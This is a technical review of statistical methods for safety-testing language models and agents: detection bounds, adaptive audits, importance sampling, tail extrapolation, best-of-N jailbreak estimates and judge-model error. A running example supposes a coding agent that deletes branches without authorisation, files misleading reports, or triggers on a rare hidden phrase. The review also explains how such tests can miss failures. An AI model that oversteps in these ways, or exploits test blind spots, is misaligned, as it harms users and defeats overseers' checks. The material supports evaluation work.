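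For dangerous abilities, the uncertainty is one-sided. A model that completes a task has shown that it can do it, so the result is a lower bound on its abilities, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how far the true level may be above this bound. They place dangers on a single scale of severity, y. The system's true level is y_t, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test has detected an ability. The sensitivity r(y) describes how well the tests cover each level. If the system has crossed a threshold y*, the probability that the tests have missed this is

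exp(−∫ r(y) dy),

where the integral runs from y* to y_t.

If the sensitivity r is constant, the chance of having missed the crossing is e^(−r(y_t − y*)), which falls to 5% only when the system is about 3/r above the threshold. As in the zero-failure rule, the 3 appears because every opportunity to detect the danger has to fail. If r is 2 per unit of severity, a system can be 1.5 units over the threshold before that chance falls to 5%. On average, the estimate will be about half a unit too low.

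The calculation assumes that tests never give false alarms and that all dangers fit on one scale. Evaluators also need to know r, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that accurate figures will usually be hard to get. They recommend dividing the testing budget between dangers close to the current estimate and more severe ones. If all the tests are close to the current estimate, a system that improves quickly could cross a more serious threshold without any test to detect it.

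## Can better-chosen tests replace more tests?

The zero-failure rule requires about 3/p0 clean runs, most of them on tasks that the agent would almost never get wrong. A tester can get more evidence from each run by choosing tasks based on earlier results, running risky tasks more often than users would, extrapolating from events common enough to measure, or looking inside the model. Each method adds an assumption, usually about failures that the tester hasn't yet seen.

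### Choosing the next prompt from the results so far

Language models generate their output partly at random, so a model can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a fixed list of prompts, each with its own pass rate, and estimate how many of these rates lie above a threshold such as 95%. After every run, they update the probability γ that the prompt's pass rate is below the threshold. The uncertainty about the count is the sum of γ(1 − γ) over all prompts, so a prompt contributes most when γ is near one half. The algorithm calculates the expected reduction in this sum from one more run of each prompt, then runs the prompt with the largest.

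On two benchmarks for agents, this took 43–44% fewer runs than running all prompts equally often, and on a benchmark that compares two chatbots, it took less than half as many. On a safety test in which GPT-4o mini had to refuse 100 harmful prompts, it saved almost no runs at a threshold of 95%, but 54–84% of them at thresholds of 80% or lower.

The zero-failure rule explains the difference. With a uniform prior, if the model refuses a prompt every time, it takes 13 runs to reach a 95% probability that its refusal rate on that prompt is above 80%. It takes 58 runs for a threshold of 95% and 298 for 99%. If nearly every prompt needs 58 runs, hardly any runs can be moved from one prompt to another. So the saving is smallest when the threshold is strict and the model nearly always meets it, which is when a safety test most needs the saving.

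Kher and colleagues also assume that the results for one prompt carry no information about another, and their conclusions apply only to the prompts on the list. Their method gives a probability that depends on a prior, and this probability doesn't limit the rate of false passes the way δ does.

### Looking for a weak spot

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an auditor to search for failures without a fixed list. It defines a failure mode as a subgroup that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs (5% in the paper's experiments) and on which the system's average score is below a threshold q. Before each observation, the auditor picks a suspicious subgroup based on the results so far and draws a random input from it. The auditor then bets on a low score, as in the anytime-valid test described earlier,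 and fails the system if the capital reaches 20. The chance of wrongly failing a system is at most 5%, however the auditor chooses the subgroups.

Testing a system where it is weakest can fail it very quickly. Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model program that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. If the threshold were 83%, an auditor who sampled only from a subgroup with 58% agreement, and bet accordingly, would need about 18 observations on average to fail the system. In a simulation where the auditor knew the weak spot, reaching a verdict took 15 to 25 observations. An auditor that had to learn where to look, by retraining a small neural network after every annotation, took longer. It still detected more failure modes than sampling plans fixed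 in advance, which often passed systems that had one.

Passing a system takes longer. The auditor has to set a budget of m observations, and Zhou and colleagues prove that before the m-th one, no anytime-valid test can pass sound systems more often than its accepted error rate, because an auditor who has found no problem so far may still find one. After that, the capital from a second series of bets has to reach 20, and each good result multiplies it by at most 1/q. This takes at least 17 good results if q is 83%. If q is 99%, it takes at least 299 on top of the budget, the same number the zero-failure rule requires.

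A pass shows only that the auditor didn't find a failure mode. It supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing subgroup whenever one exists. A weak auditor therefore passes more systems, and passes them sooner. When the system had no failure mode, the more capable auditors needed more observations to reach a pass.

### Running risky tasks more often

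A tester who knows which tasks are risky can use importance sampling, which means including more of those tasks in the test and correcting for this afterwards. If a task has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, the tester multiplies its result by the weight p(x)/q(x). If a failure counts as 1 and a clean run as 0, the average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate in normal use. Off-policy evaluation uses weights in the same way, but to correct for a different policy rather than a different mixture of tasks.

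Suppose the coding agent fails only when a user asks it to delete old branches.

| Kind of task | Share in use | Share in the test | Weight | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting old branches | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 5% |
| Everything else | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0% |

The failure rate in use is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. Estimating it to within half its value takes about 30,700 runs on randomly drawn tasks. In the test mixture, each run has a 2.5% chance of failing, and each failure is given a weight of 0.02. The weighted average is still 0.0005, but the variance is about 0.00001 instead of 0.0005, so about 600 runs are enough, roughly a fiftieth as many.

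Now suppose that "everything else" includes repositories with an unusual layout, that these make up 0.5% of all tasks, and that the agent fails on 40% of them. The true failure rate is then 0.25%. Only one or two of the 600 runs will be on such a repository, and there is about a 55% chance that none of those one or two runs fails. If none does, the estimate is still about 0.05%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.025% to 0.075%. The agent would pass under a limit of 0.1%, although its true failure rate is two and a half times that limit.

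The tester would see no sign of the problem in those results. If one of the unusual repositories produces a failure, its weight of 1.98 raises the estimate to about 0.38%. Over many repetitions, the low and high estimates average out to the correct value, but a developer runs the test once. If the tester had run only branch tasks, the estimate would be too low every time, and more runs would narrow the interval around the wrong value.

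The remedy is to run many ordinary tasks as well. If the tester allots 0.075 percentage points of the 0.1% limit to branch tasks and 0.025 to everything else, checking the second part takes about 12,000 runs without a failure. A reliable test on randomly drawn tasks needs at least about 17,000 runs on average for an agent with a 0.05% failure rate, so importance sampling might save a quarter of the runs. It can estimate a known danger in few runs, but a pass also has to cover dangers the tester hasn't thought of.

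The tester must also know how common the risky tasks are in actual use. If users asked for branch deletions in 3% of tasks instead of the assumed 1%, the true failure rate from these tasks would be three times the estimate.

Importance sampling can also change the model's answers instead of its inputs. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) describe how Angell and colleagues steer a model towards unsafe answers to a fixed prompt, sample from it and reweight the answers to represent the original model. They report substantial savings over ordinary sampling. The reweighting carries the same risk if the steered model rarely gives some kind of harmful answer that the original gives.

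### Extrapolating to rarer events

A test of 1,000 prompts may produce no failure even though some of those prompts would fail once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small probabilities to predict failures among far more prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability, P, is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They turn P into a score, −ln(−ln P), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They then fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high. Extending the line predicts the highest score, and so the highest P, to expect in a larger set. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, shows that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line straight.

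For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 tasks typically has a 0.01% chance of failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Then −ln P falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln P is multiplied by 0.75 each time the number of tasks grows tenfold. The riskiest of 10,000 tasks should then have a failure probability of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

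Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

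The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on the same kind of average. An estimate like this can warn a developer that a behaviour will probably appear after release, but it can't show that a failure rate is below a limit unless the forecast is several orders of magnitude below that limit.

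The method also saves fewer runs than the numbers of prompts suggest. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate from the model's output probabilities without generating any answers. When they counted any wording of the harmful information, they had to sample at least 100 answers per prompt. The coding agent can delete a branch in many ways, so its tester would also have to run each task repeatedly. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each takes 100,000 runs, and 100 runs of a task are unlikely to produce a failure whose probability is far below 1%.

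Jones and colleagues assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. Their largest forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts would be too expensive. They expect the line to extend that far, but they haven't tested it.

A second kind of extrapolation concerns an attacker who sends the same harmful request again and again until the model complies. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt, that attempts are independent, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that the model still resists after N attempts then shrinks roughly as N^(−α). If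 the tester has measured the share after n attempts,

share resisted after N ≈ (share resisted after n) × (n/N)^α.

If the model still resists 30% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, it will resist only about 12% after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. They did this for 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6.05 at worst. The usual calculation, which uses each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points on average. It treats a request that didn't succeed in 100 attempts as one that can never succeed, which is the same mistake as concluding from 50 clean runs that an agent never fails.

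The method needs only a tenth of the attempts, and its errors are small enough for many purposes. But nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which understates the risk, and two were too high. The success rates after 1,000 attempts were between 72% and 100%, so these results show that the formula works for attacks that usually succeed in the end. They provide little evidence about a system that has to stay under 1%. If none of the first 100 attempts succeeded, the tester would have almost nothing to estimate α from.

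### Using the model's internal calculations

A clean run usually doesn't show how close the model came to failing, but a tester with access to the model's internal calculations can sometimes measure this. In a very simple setting, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked how often random input would make a language model choose one particular rare token. The model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and in their experiments it always chose the token with the highest logit.

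Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. The true probabilities, which they measured by running 4.3 billion inputs per case, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 calls to the model, so plain sampling would almost never produce the token.

One approach, importance sampling, uses gradients to find inputs that raise the target token's logit. The other, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a single failing input. It records the activations, the numbers the model computes just before the logits, and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real samples give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger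 condition than being uncorrelated.

Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still saw promise in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when its search finds no failing input, which is when a safety tester most needs an estimate.

Parulekar and Liu used the same benchmark two years later and judged importance sampling less favourably. For the rarest tokens, it often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of zero. Extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The two papers differ partly because Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates to fit the known true probabilities before comparing them, which a tester couldn't do in practice. Parulekar and Liu used a measure that stays finite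 at zero and doesn't need this adjustment.

They also introduced a method that approaches the rare event in stages. It starts with typical activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies them, varies the copies at random and repeats the process with a stricter requirement. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each stage. If half survive each time, an event with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 stages. The random variation has to follow the true distribution of activations, which Parulekar and Liu approximate with a fitted formula. They traced some severe underestimates to the formula's poor fit in the tails.

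Which method is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method had the smallest error on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. An authority worried about false passes might therefore prefer extrapolation, but it can still underestimate, and neither method gives an upper limit with a known error probability.

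These experiments concern a single token from a model with at most four layers. An unauthorised deletion by a coding agent can involve thousands of tokens, and a judge decides only afterwards whether it was a failure. No one can yet identify the region of activations that corresponds to such a failure, so the method cannot yet reduce the 299 clean runs needed.

### Average-case and worst-case thresholds

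So far the 1% limit has applied to the average over users' tasks. A threshold can also apply to the worst case, requiring the agent to stay under 1% on every kind of task, or against every version of an attack. Suppose the agent always deletes the main branch when a repository contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one task in ten million. This hardly changes the agent's average failure rate, but its worst-case failure rate is 100%. A tester who draws tasks at random needs about 30 million runs to have a 95% chance of encountering the phrase at least once.

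A system can pass one threshold and fail the other on the same data. GPT-4o mini refused most of the 100 harmful prompts nearly every time, but according to Kher and colleagues, there is a 90% probability that it refuses at least one of them less than 2% of the time. That weakness has little effect on the average over all the prompts, but a user who wants the harmful answer needs only that one prompt.

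An average-case threshold suits accidental failures in ordinary use, as long as no single failure is catastrophic. If someone is looking for the agent's weak spot, how often it comes up in ordinary use hardly matters, and the authority needs a worst-case threshold. The tester then has to search for the maximum failure rate.

*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a hypothesis test for image classifiers. An attacker makes small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it, and can choose the attack's settings, such as the number of steps and their size. To meet the safety threshold, the model must limit the attack's success rate to 10% of images under every setting on a finite list. For each setting, the tester runs the attack on 1,000 images and calculates a p-value, which is small if a model over the limit would be unlikely to allow so few successes. The model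 passes if the largest p-value is at most 5%, which allows the attack about 80 successes under its best setting. As with the agent that had to pass in all ten task categories, requiring a pass under every setting keeps the chance of a false pass at 5% without any correction for the number of settings.

Trying 100 settings on 1,000 images each takes 100,000 attacks. To avoid trying every setting, PROSAC uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth surface to the p-values found so far and next tries a setting where the p-value might be highest. In a check on one model with 100 settings, this gave a higher p-value, and so a stricter test, than trying all of them. But if the search misses the worst setting, the p-value is too small and an unsafe model may pass. Feng and colleagues allow for this with a cut-off stricter than 5%. Their theorem gives the size of the adjustment only up to an unspecified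 constant, and it assumes the p-value changes smoothly from one setting to the next.

A pass also applies only to the attack the tester ran, with a fixed limit on how much it may change the image. Feng and colleagues don't let the attacker choose that limit, because no model could withstand unlimited changes. Their test controls false passes but not false fails, so it may reject safe models.

The coding agent has no comparable list of settings. An attacker could put any text into a repository, and two texts that differ by one word can have very different effects, so the result on one text may not help a tester choose the next one to try. A tester can still search, and a single reproducible failure may be enough to fail the agent. If the search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the same search has found weaknesses in models known to have them. Attackers can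 also keep searching after the test ends.

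## What if the prompts, the users and the judge are not a known model?

The policy test for MDPs needs states that recur, a simulator of the system's surroundings, a known starting distribution and known rewards, none of which is available for a coding agent built on a language model.

The agent's state is the whole history of its run, which almost never recurs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible requests of only 20 tokens. The tester can't estimate transition probabilities by counting, because nearly every state she sees will appear only once.

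She also has no generative model of users and tools. She can put a copy of a repository into a chosen condition, but she can't sample what a real user will type after the agent's third failed attempt, or what a web search will return next month. A second language model can play the user, as in the UK AI Security Institute's sabotage tests, but the results then apply to simulated users. The starting distribution is the mix of requests real users will send, which nobody knows before release. The reward is a judge's opinion of whether the run failed.

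Tests on whole runs remain valid when the prompts, users and judge are not a known model, because the binomial calculations don't use states or transitions. The tests require independent runs on tasks drawn from some distribution and a correct verdict on each run, and their conclusions hold for that distribution. In practice, runs are often correlated, judges make mistakes, and the test tasks may differ from those the system is given in use.

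### Ten runs of the same prompt

Suppose the tester writes 100 prompts and runs the agent ten times on each. Some prompts are riskier than others, so two runs of the same prompt tend to have the same result. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts. At ρ = 0, repeating a prompt is as informative as using a new one, and at ρ = 1, a repeat adds no information.

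With n prompts and T runs of each, the average result has a variance of

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance of the failure rate from prompt to prompt and σ_w² is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Independent runs would give the same variance if there were

nT / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

of them. This is the effective sample size. For 100 prompts, ten runs each and ρ = 0.5, it is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. Even an unlimited number of repeats would raise it only to n/ρ, or 200.

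A correlation of 0.5 is realistic, at least for tests of ability. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. Most agents ran 64 times per question. The variance formula above comes from this paper, but the paper also recommends a standard error that divides by nT as if all runs were independent. In the example with 100 prompts, that standard error would be too small by a factor of 2.3.

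Correlation also makes a clean record weaker evidence. Suppose an agent fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the others, so its failure rate is 1% and ρ is about 0.5. If the tester runs 100 random prompts ten times each, the agent has about a 13% chance of passing all 1,000 runs. With 1,000 different prompts run once each, the chance is about 0.004%. A tester who doesn't know ρ can safely count only one run per prompt, so a clean record on 100 prompts gives an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, however often she repeats them.

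### Clustered standard errors

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed a remedy from the social sciences for tests whose questions come in related groups, or clusters. Clustered standard errors estimate the effect of the correlation from the results themselves:

SE² = SE_naive² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄),

where N is the total number of results, s_ic is result i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall average. If two results in a cluster tend to lie on the same side of the average, their product is positive and the standard error grows. The ten runs of one prompt can be treated as a cluster in the same way.

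On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the test was about a ninth as informative as the same number of independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller measured the threefold increase on different questions about the same passage. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, attributes the increase to sampling the same item repeatedly, but Miller's result doesn't show how much repeats matter for a particular agent.

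When there are no failures, clustered standard errors have the same defect as the textbook formula: the interval shrinks to a point.

### More prompts or more repeats?

For a fixed number of runs, using new prompts is always at least as good as repeating the same ones, because repeats reduce only the second term of the variance. In an example by Mustahsan and colleagues, where σ_b² is five times σ_w², spreading 400 runs over 100 prompts instead of ten reduces the standard error by 68%.

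Repeats make sense when prompts are expensive to prepare. If a new prompt costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per prompt is

√(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

At ρ = 0.5, ten runs per prompt are the best choice only if preparing a prompt costs as much as 100 runs. In Miller's example, the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Running each prompt a second time reduces the variance by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

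Testers can also make repeats agree by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature 0, the model should always choose the most probable next token. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In a true/false test where the probability of the right answer is spread evenly between one third and one, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the average score from 67% to 75%. A coding agent that takes a wrong step 30% of the time at its normal setting might never take it at temperature 0, and the test would miss the failure.

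### What repeated runs have shown

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how well one run predicts a model's usual response to a prompt. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received every request 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label.

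For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority label 92.5% of the time. Agreement rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. When Larsen compared runs only with others at the same temperature, a single run agreed 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. All these figures are somewhat too high, because Larsen drew the single runs from the same set that determined the majority.

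The majority label also leaves out part of the risk. A prompt with 17 refusals and three compliances is labeled "refusal", even though the model complied in 15% of the runs. One run is too few to judge that prompt, but one run on each of many random prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. Larsen's advice to run each prompt at least three times suits a tester who wants to know which prompts are dangerous. A tester who wants only the average learns more by using the extra runs on new prompts.

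An attacker can try the same prompt again after a refusal. Of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model, 454 produced at least one compliance. Larsen estimated that an attacker using one of those 454 would typically need about two attempts to get one.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used far fewer prompts and more repeats. The main experiment tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from 18 risk categories. With three runs per prompt at temperature 0, the models' average safety scores ranged from about 0.77 to 0.99. Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. For every model, fewer prompts got through all their runs without a failure than in the three-run test.

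This is unsurprising, because a prompt has more chances to fail in 100 runs than in three. It doesn't show that the three-run test underestimated the average failure rate. Broadwater argues that models with comparable scores can differ substantially in their failure rates, but scores of 0.77 and 0.99 are far apart. Repeating the same prompts also adds little information about new ones. At ρ = 0.5, the 9,000 runs per model at temperature 0 give about as much information as 178 independent ones. Broadwater acknowledges that intervals that assume independent runs may be too narrow, and avoids this when comparing temperatures by resampling whole prompts.

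The results at temperature 0 show how much the verdict can depend on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| All of these and gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% |

If these were the true rates and the limit were 5%, GPT-OSS would pass under the first two definitions and fail under the third.

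A lower temperature is not always safer. GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. In a preliminary test, Gemma's rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) reports the same preliminary rates but puts the number of prompts in the main comparison at about 225. The two papers describe essentially the same study, so they don't confirm each other.

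### A guarantee for the next repository

A company that installs the coding agent may use it in the same repository every day. It needs to know how reliable the agent will be there, which an average over all repositories doesn't show. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, offer a guarantee for this situation. They call each environment a task and assume that tasks come from one unknown distribution. If each repository is a task, the method works as follows:

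1. Draw n repositories at random and run the agent m times in each.
2. For each repository, calculate a lower limit on the agent's success rate that is wrong with probability at most β.
3. Count the repositories whose lower limit is below the required success rate. Call this number k.
4. Calculate a share ε such that, with confidence 1 − δ, the agent reaches the required rate in at least 1 − ε of all repositories.

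Step 4 has to allow for wrong limits. The theorem requires only that at least K of the n − k limits that meet the requirement are correct. The share ε is the solution of

P[Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K] − (1 − δ/(n + 1)) = P[Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K],

where Bin(n, q) is the number of successes in n independent trials with success probability q. The tester can try every K and keep the smallest ε, which is why the formula divides δ by n + 1.

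As with other tests on whole runs, the number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the agent's world. Schnitzer and colleagues tested the method on a grid world, two simulated robots that learn to move, and a navigation problem. In every case, the guarantee was consistent with about 10 million further runs.

This guarantee still takes many runs. The grid-world experiment used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, β = 0.01% and δ = 1%. If the coding agent completed 200,000 runs in this design without a failure, the tester could be 99% confident that its failure rate is below 0.92% in about 93% of repositories. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 7%, where the agent could fail every time. One run in each of 200,000 repositories, with no failures, would give an upper limit of about 0.002% on the average failure rate, also with 99% confidence.

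Schnitzer and colleagues explain that repeated runs in a task are not independent, so a guarantee about a single future run can use only one run per task. A guarantee about long-term reliability in a new task can use all the runs. Both guarantees require the new task to come from the same distribution as the tested tasks.

### When the judge is wrong

Besides missing failures, a judge can raise false alarms. Let s again be the share of failures that it detects (its sensitivity), and f its false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs that it flags. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

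f + (s − f)p

of the runs. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the judge has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. A perfect agent then appears to fail on 0.5% of its runs, five times the limit. More runs will only make the tester surer of this wrong verdict. Missed failures have the opposite effect: if the judge misses half of them and raises no false alarms, an agent with a true rate of 0.18% will pass a long enough test.

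Judge models can easily make errors of this size. In Larsen's study, two judges labelled the same 35,000 or so responses. One labelled 5.6% of them as compliant, and the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled 8.3% as compliant. Haiku also gave different labels to identical responses in 0.4% of pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.6% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

If the tester knows s and f, she can correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) does this by requiring the flagged share to be below f + (s − f)p0, instead of requiring p to be below p0. With s = 90%, f = 0.5% and p0 = 0.1%, the new limit is about 0.59%. The tester has to distinguish this from 0.5%, the flagged share for a perfect agent. At δ = 5%, that takes at least about 37,000 runs on average, compared with about 2,650 if the judge made no mistakes.

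### The cost of human labels

The tester usually has to estimate s and f from runs that both a human and the judge have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses such a calibration set and notes that most evaluations with judge models report a single estimate without an interval. Feng and colleagues lower the limit further to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of s and f. The agent passes if the flagged share is below

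f + (s − f)p0 − z √( v/n_J + p0² s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p0)² f(1 − f)/n₀ ).

Here n_J is the number of runs that only the judge has labelled, and v is the variance of one such label for an agent at the limit. The calibration set contains n₁ failures and n₀ clean runs, and z is 1.645 for δ = 5%.

When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false-alarm rate. In the example, even with unlimited judge labels, the calibration set would need about 16,800 human-labelled clean runs for a perfect agent to have a 50% chance of passing, and about 67,000 for a 95% chance. Without a judge, a human could pass the agent after checking 2,995 runs and finding no failures.

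The correction works better when the limit is high. Feng and colleagues' main comparison uses a limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. By their formula, a judge with sensitivity s = 90% and false-alarm rate f = 10% can reduce the number of human labels by up to about a quarter at that limit. At a limit of 0.1%, a judge with the same sensitivity saves labels only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.07%. Feng and colleagues found a large gap between their test and an ideal version that knows s and f exactly. They say their guarantee holds for finite samples, but the formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be unreliable when a calibration set contains only a few errors.

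*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the two sets of labels with outside bounds on the judge's error rates. These bounds would have to be very tight to help here. Knowing only that the judge falsely flags fewer than 1% of clean runs would not settle whether an agent meets a limit of 0.1%.

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, removes the judge's bias on average without requiring s and f. It averages the judge's labels over all runs, then adds the average difference between the human's and the judge's labels on the runs that have both. The number of human labels needed depends on how much those differences vary. For an agent at the 0.1% limit, the human and the judge in the example disagree on about 0.51% of runs, nearly always because of false alarms. The differences have about five times the variance of the human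 labels, so the tester needs about five times as many human labels as she would without a judge.

Giving the judge's labels a smaller weight avoids this loss, but even the best weight saves only about 14% of the human labels. At a failure rate of 25%, a judge with s = 90% and f = 10% can save up to 57%. Feng and colleagues found in their experiments that variants of prediction-powered inference were better than their own test at passing safe models, but they argue that their test is still useful because it shows what kind of mistakes the judge makes.

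For rare failures, it is cheaper to have a human check only the runs that the judge flags. If the agent is perfect, 2,995 runs produce about 15 false alarms, which the human can dismiss. To guard against a judge that misses failures, the tester can mix in some known failures and pass the agent only if the judge flags all of them. With three planted failures, an agent at the 0.1% limit passes with probability

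s³(1 − 0.001s)²⁹⁹⁵,

which is at most 5% whatever s is. A judge with low sensitivity is more likely to miss the agent's real failures, but it is also more likely to miss a planted one. In this example, the human checks about 18 runs instead of 2,995.

This calculation assumes that the planted failures are as easy to detect as real ones. A judge that always notices a deleted branch may still miss a misleading report. Three planted failures can't represent all the ways a coding agent might overstep, so the tester should plant many more. She then also needs a rule that tolerates a few misses, because even a good judge will usually miss at least one, which would otherwise prevent a safe agent from passing.

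### Tasks that the test leaves out

Suppose 20% of an agent's tasks in use are database migrations, but the test contains none. Even if the tester knew the agent never fails on the other 80%, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 20%. More runs on the same types of task would not narrow this range.

*The geometry of AI validation* (Fitas, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Each test measures a weighted average of the system's reliability over different conditions, such as types of task. Reliability in use is another weighted average. If the weights in use are a combination of the test weights, perfectly precise test results determine reliability in use. Otherwise, the largest possible uncertainty is the distance between the weights in use and the closest combination of test weights. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all conditions. In the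 example, the weights in use are 0.8 and 0.2, and the test weights are 1 and 0. The closest combination is 0.8 times the test weights, which leaves a distance of 0.2.

If the test differs from actual use only in its proportions of each task type, the tester can reweight the results for each type, as in importance sampling. A single average is less informative. If half the test tasks are migrations and the agent fails on 1% of all test tasks, its failure rate in use could be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, depending on which type the failures came from.

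Selection can also create conditions that the test hardly covers. Some agents write several candidate solutions and submit the one with the highest score from an automatic ranking. Suppose the tester knows exactly how often the submitted solution is correct when the agent chooses from 1, 2, and so on up to m candidates, but users will run it with N. Fitas shows that, if the candidates are independent, the largest possible uncertainty about the success rate with N candidates is

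1 + 2 Σ_(r=1..m) (−1)^r cos^(2N)(rπ/(2(m + 1))).

For m = 10 and N = 100, this is about 0.74. If the agent succeeds half the time with every number of candidates up to ten, its success rate with 100 could be anywhere from about 13% to 87%. The best of 100 candidates usually has a score in the top few percent, and the smaller tests provide little information about how reliable such high-scoring solutions are. This range is a worst case, and it is much narrower if reliability never falls as the score rises and changes only gradually.

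Fitas recommends covering the missing conditions first and then running more independent tasks. But the theorem applies only if the tester knows or can estimate how common each condition is in use, and she can't use it to find conditions she has overlooked.

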